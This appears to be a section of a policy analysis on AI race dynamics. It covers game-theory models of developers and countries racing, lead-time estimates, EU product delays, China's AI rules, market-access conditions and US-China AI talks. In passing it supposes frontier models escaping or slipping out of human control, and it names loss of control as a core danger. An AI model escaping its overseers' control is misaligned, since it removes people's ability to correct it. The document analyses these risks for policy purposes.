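In the five-developer race described earlier, everyone chose a speed of 0.286 and the winner's system failed 29% of the time. Suppose a law holds four of them to 0.10 but can't reach the fifth.

The free developer's best choice is then about 0.22. Its chance of winning rises from 20% to 35%, while each of the others drops to 16%, so the objection is correct that the free developer gains an advantage. But the overall chance of failure falls to 14%. Even for the four developers that the law slows down, the expected payoff rises from −0.14 without the law to just above zero.

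This result assumes that a failure would harm the unregulated developer along with everyone else, and that this developer slows down when the others do. The table shows what happens when these assumptions are relaxed.

| The free developer | Its speed under the rule | Its chance of winning | Overall failure with the rule | Overall failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffers from failure and eases off | 0.22 | 35% | 14% | 29% |
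| Keeps its old speed | 0.286 | 42% | 18% | 29% |
| Loses only the prize if a system fails | 0.35 | 47% | 22% | 33% |
| Keeps its old speed, and its system is certain to fail | 0.286 | 42% | 48% | 43% |

A developer that doesn't mind a disaster goes faster in every case, but the rule still reduces the danger because the other four are so much safer. In the last row, the rule increases the danger because it gives a better chance of winning to a developer whose victory is always a catastrophe. If the free developer keeps its old speed, this happens once its system has more than about a 79% chance of failing. It could also happen if the capped developers' staff and customers moved to the free one and helped it go much faster, above a speed of 0.45 in the example.

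Some governments fear a foreign victory even if the winning system works. The rule raises the chance that an unregulated foreign developer wins with a working system from 14% to 28%. A government that thought this outcome as bad as a disaster would face a 43% chance of a bad outcome without the rule and 42% with it, so it would have almost no reason to regulate alone. If it thought a foreign victory half as bad as a disaster, the rule would clearly be worth having. People who agree about the technical risks can therefore disagree about a national rule because they disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be.

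### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reach a less encouraging result. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

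- *A* is the value of being first, and *B* is the value of being second.
- *q* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when the other accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is the loss that both countries suffer if either of them accelerates.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *q*. It gains (0.5 − *q*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates regardless of what the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

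For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *q* is 0.25, a country that accelerates alone gains 2 before the shared loss.

| Shared loss | Both at baseline | Accelerating alone | At baseline while the other accelerates | Both accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, neither country would leave the baseline pace if it trusted the other. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 3 if it accelerates too and only 1 if it doesn't, so it accelerates. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries with a common interest in restraint need ways to share information and verify each other's actions.

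Their model supports the objection to a national rule because a single accelerating country brings the whole shared loss. A country that slows down alone is no safer and is less likely to be first. In the five-developer example, by contrast, the danger depends on who wins, so every developer that slows down reduces it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption about the shared loss would change the game. If the loss came only when the winner had accelerated, a country in the example would prefer to slow down alone once *c* exceeded 8.

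Each assumption suits a different danger. If any advanced model can help terrorists make a weapon, one careless country may be enough to cause the harm, wherever it stands in the race. If the danger is losing control of the first system that far exceeds human ability, who builds that system matters much more.

The RAND report also lets countries choose a pace over many periods until AGI arrives. They earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country fixes its pace in advance, both can keep to the baseline when:

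[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(0.5 − *q*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given period, *C* is what a country earns in that period if both countries keep to the baseline pace, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. With *c* at 1, the second bracket equals 1. For restraint to hold, *C* has to exceed *F* by only 0.11 if *p* is 90%, but by 1 if *p* is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Customers who pay for reliable systems can raise *C*, and competition on safety then makes an international agreement easier to keep.

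### How much delay a lead can absorb

Abiri's first argument against the Regulation Sacrifice is that AI leads don't last. He notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure dates from early 2025, and a small difference in test scores can still represent months of work. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them, so the lag for open-weight models was similar. The gap may have changed since then.

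A short lead supports arguments both for and against regulation. Deregulating to gain a few months doesn't bring lasting security, but a rule that delays developers by a few months could let rivals catch up.

A compulsory six-week test would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead if all work on the next model stopped during the test, and less than that in practice because work would continue. In Gan's model, a shared limit on research lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. If only American developers accepted that limit and Chinese developers could keep advancing without help, the Americans would lose their lead long before the race ended. The objection is therefore weak against testing, audits and incident reports, but strong against a severe limit on how fast one country's developers can advance.

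However, followers may not be able to keep advancing unaided. They learn from the leaders' published research and train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so some would slow down if the leaders did. They also need chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American policy at the time, so his estimate calls for some caution. That month the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Export controls can slow a foreign rival without its consent, which makes a domestic safety rule less of a competitive disadvantage. They also give China a reason to build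 its own chips, and Bessent gave that as the reason China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips.

### What European rules have delayed

Companies have released several AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere, or withheld them there:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British launch | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
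| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | The September 2024 licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, especially privacy law on training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in March 2025, five months after its American launch | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

All three cases began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the companies mainly blamed privacy or competition law. The cases show that European law can delay AI products, but they aren't evidence that safety duties do. The companies also had a reason to exaggerate the law's effect, because they were lobbying against some of these rules at the time.

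These delays mostly hurt Europeans. Meta could train and sell the same models elsewhere, so it gave up some customers but kept competing with other developers. A European startup that wanted to build on those models was worse off. Safety rules can have the same effect if a developer would rather leave a market than comply.

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can also speed companies up. He cites an American pilot programme in which 67% of participants said a risk-management framework had streamlined their work, and a study in which financial technology firms raised 15% more money after entering a regulatory sandbox, where they could test products under supervision. Neither is much evidence about a compulsory test of a frontier model. There is contrary evidence from research on the EU's privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps on Google's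 store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

### Whether European duties change conduct elsewhere

European rules can also reach people outside Europe, because a company will follow an EU rule worldwide if that is cheaper than running two versions of its business. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. In 2018, Microsoft responded to the EU's privacy law by extending the law's main rights to customers everywhere, while Facebook responded by moving about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones.

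A frontier developer can easily limit its compliance with some duties to the places that impose them. For example, it can label AI-generated images only in Europe, or leave out a feature there. Other duties affect its product everywhere, because it normally trains one model for the whole world. If it protects the model's weights from theft to satisfy the EU, the same protection covers the copy it sells in Brazil. The results of tests for dangerous capabilities also apply to the model wherever it is sold.

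There is still little evidence that the AI Act has changed conduct this way. Most of the companies that signed the EU Code had already published safety frameworks, so their worldwide policies might be much the same without it. The final version of xAI's framework, discussed earlier, is a possible exception. A developer can also keep its most capable model off the EU market by using it only inside the company, which matters most if the model is used mainly for AI research.

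### China's own binding rules

Chinese developers do much of their work outside the reach of American and European safety rules, but China regulates them too. Its measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can therefore delay a launch, which none of the American state laws allows.

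A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, privacy violations and inaccurate answers. Under the standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those it should. A developer can pass these tests without showing that its model won't help build a biological weapon or escape control. The 2023 measures also exempt research and other uses that don't reach the Chinese public.

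China's rules probably slow its developers a little, so it is wrong to describe the race as one between regulated American companies and unregulated Chinese ones. But the rules don't limit the race itself. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, calls Chinese regulation "strategically lenient" because officials don't want to disadvantage domestic companies against foreign competitors. Policymakers in each country can thus point to the other as a reason to regulate less.

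### Making market access conditional on safety tests

A government that can't regulate a developer abroad can still set conditions for selling in its own market, as aviation authorities do for foreign aircraft. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

In the race example, such a condition can work even if it covers only a minority of the market. A developer that breaks the cap expects +0.13, while one that keeps it along with the others expects +0.08. Suppose a developer that breaks the cap can still win but can't sell in markets that require compliance. If those markets make up more than 20% of the prize, the developer does better by accepting the cap. The EU produces a little under a fifth of the world's output, so alone it might fall just short. The EU and the United States together would be more than enough.

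That calculation assumes that developers are competing for sales. A government that wants AI for military power, or a company that uses its best model to do research, has much less to lose from being shut out of a market. Chinese developers also have less to lose in countries that already distrust their products. Compliance with a cap on speed is hard to observe from abroad, so regulators would have to rely on tests of the finished model or on inspectors inside the company.

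Open-weight models are the hardest to exclude. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that European law didn't apply to it. The order covered DeepSeek's own service, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights, and Microsoft had begun offering the model on its own cloud. A government could make cloud companies and large businesses use only tested models, which would cover most commercial demand, but it couldn't stop a criminal from running an untested model on a private computer.

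### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

A rule in both the United States and China would remove most of the objection, but the two governments are still far from having one. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

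On November 10, Bessent, who leads the American side, said the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

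After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account said the technology should stay under human control but didn't mention military limits, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on volny.centrum.cz.

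The governments also disagree about where wider rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, a foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

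Officials had set the next round of the US-China AI dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. On December 3, The Korea Times reported in *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. None of the measures announced by then limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's developers.

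In RAND's terms, incident reports could still help by changing what both governments believe about *c*, the shared loss. If each learned that the other's models had also escaped control, both might raise their estimate of *c* from 1 to 3, and restraint would become possible. Each would then need proof that the other was holding back. Common testing methods could provide part of that proof for released models, but a government that wanted to accelerate in secret would do so with unreleased ones.
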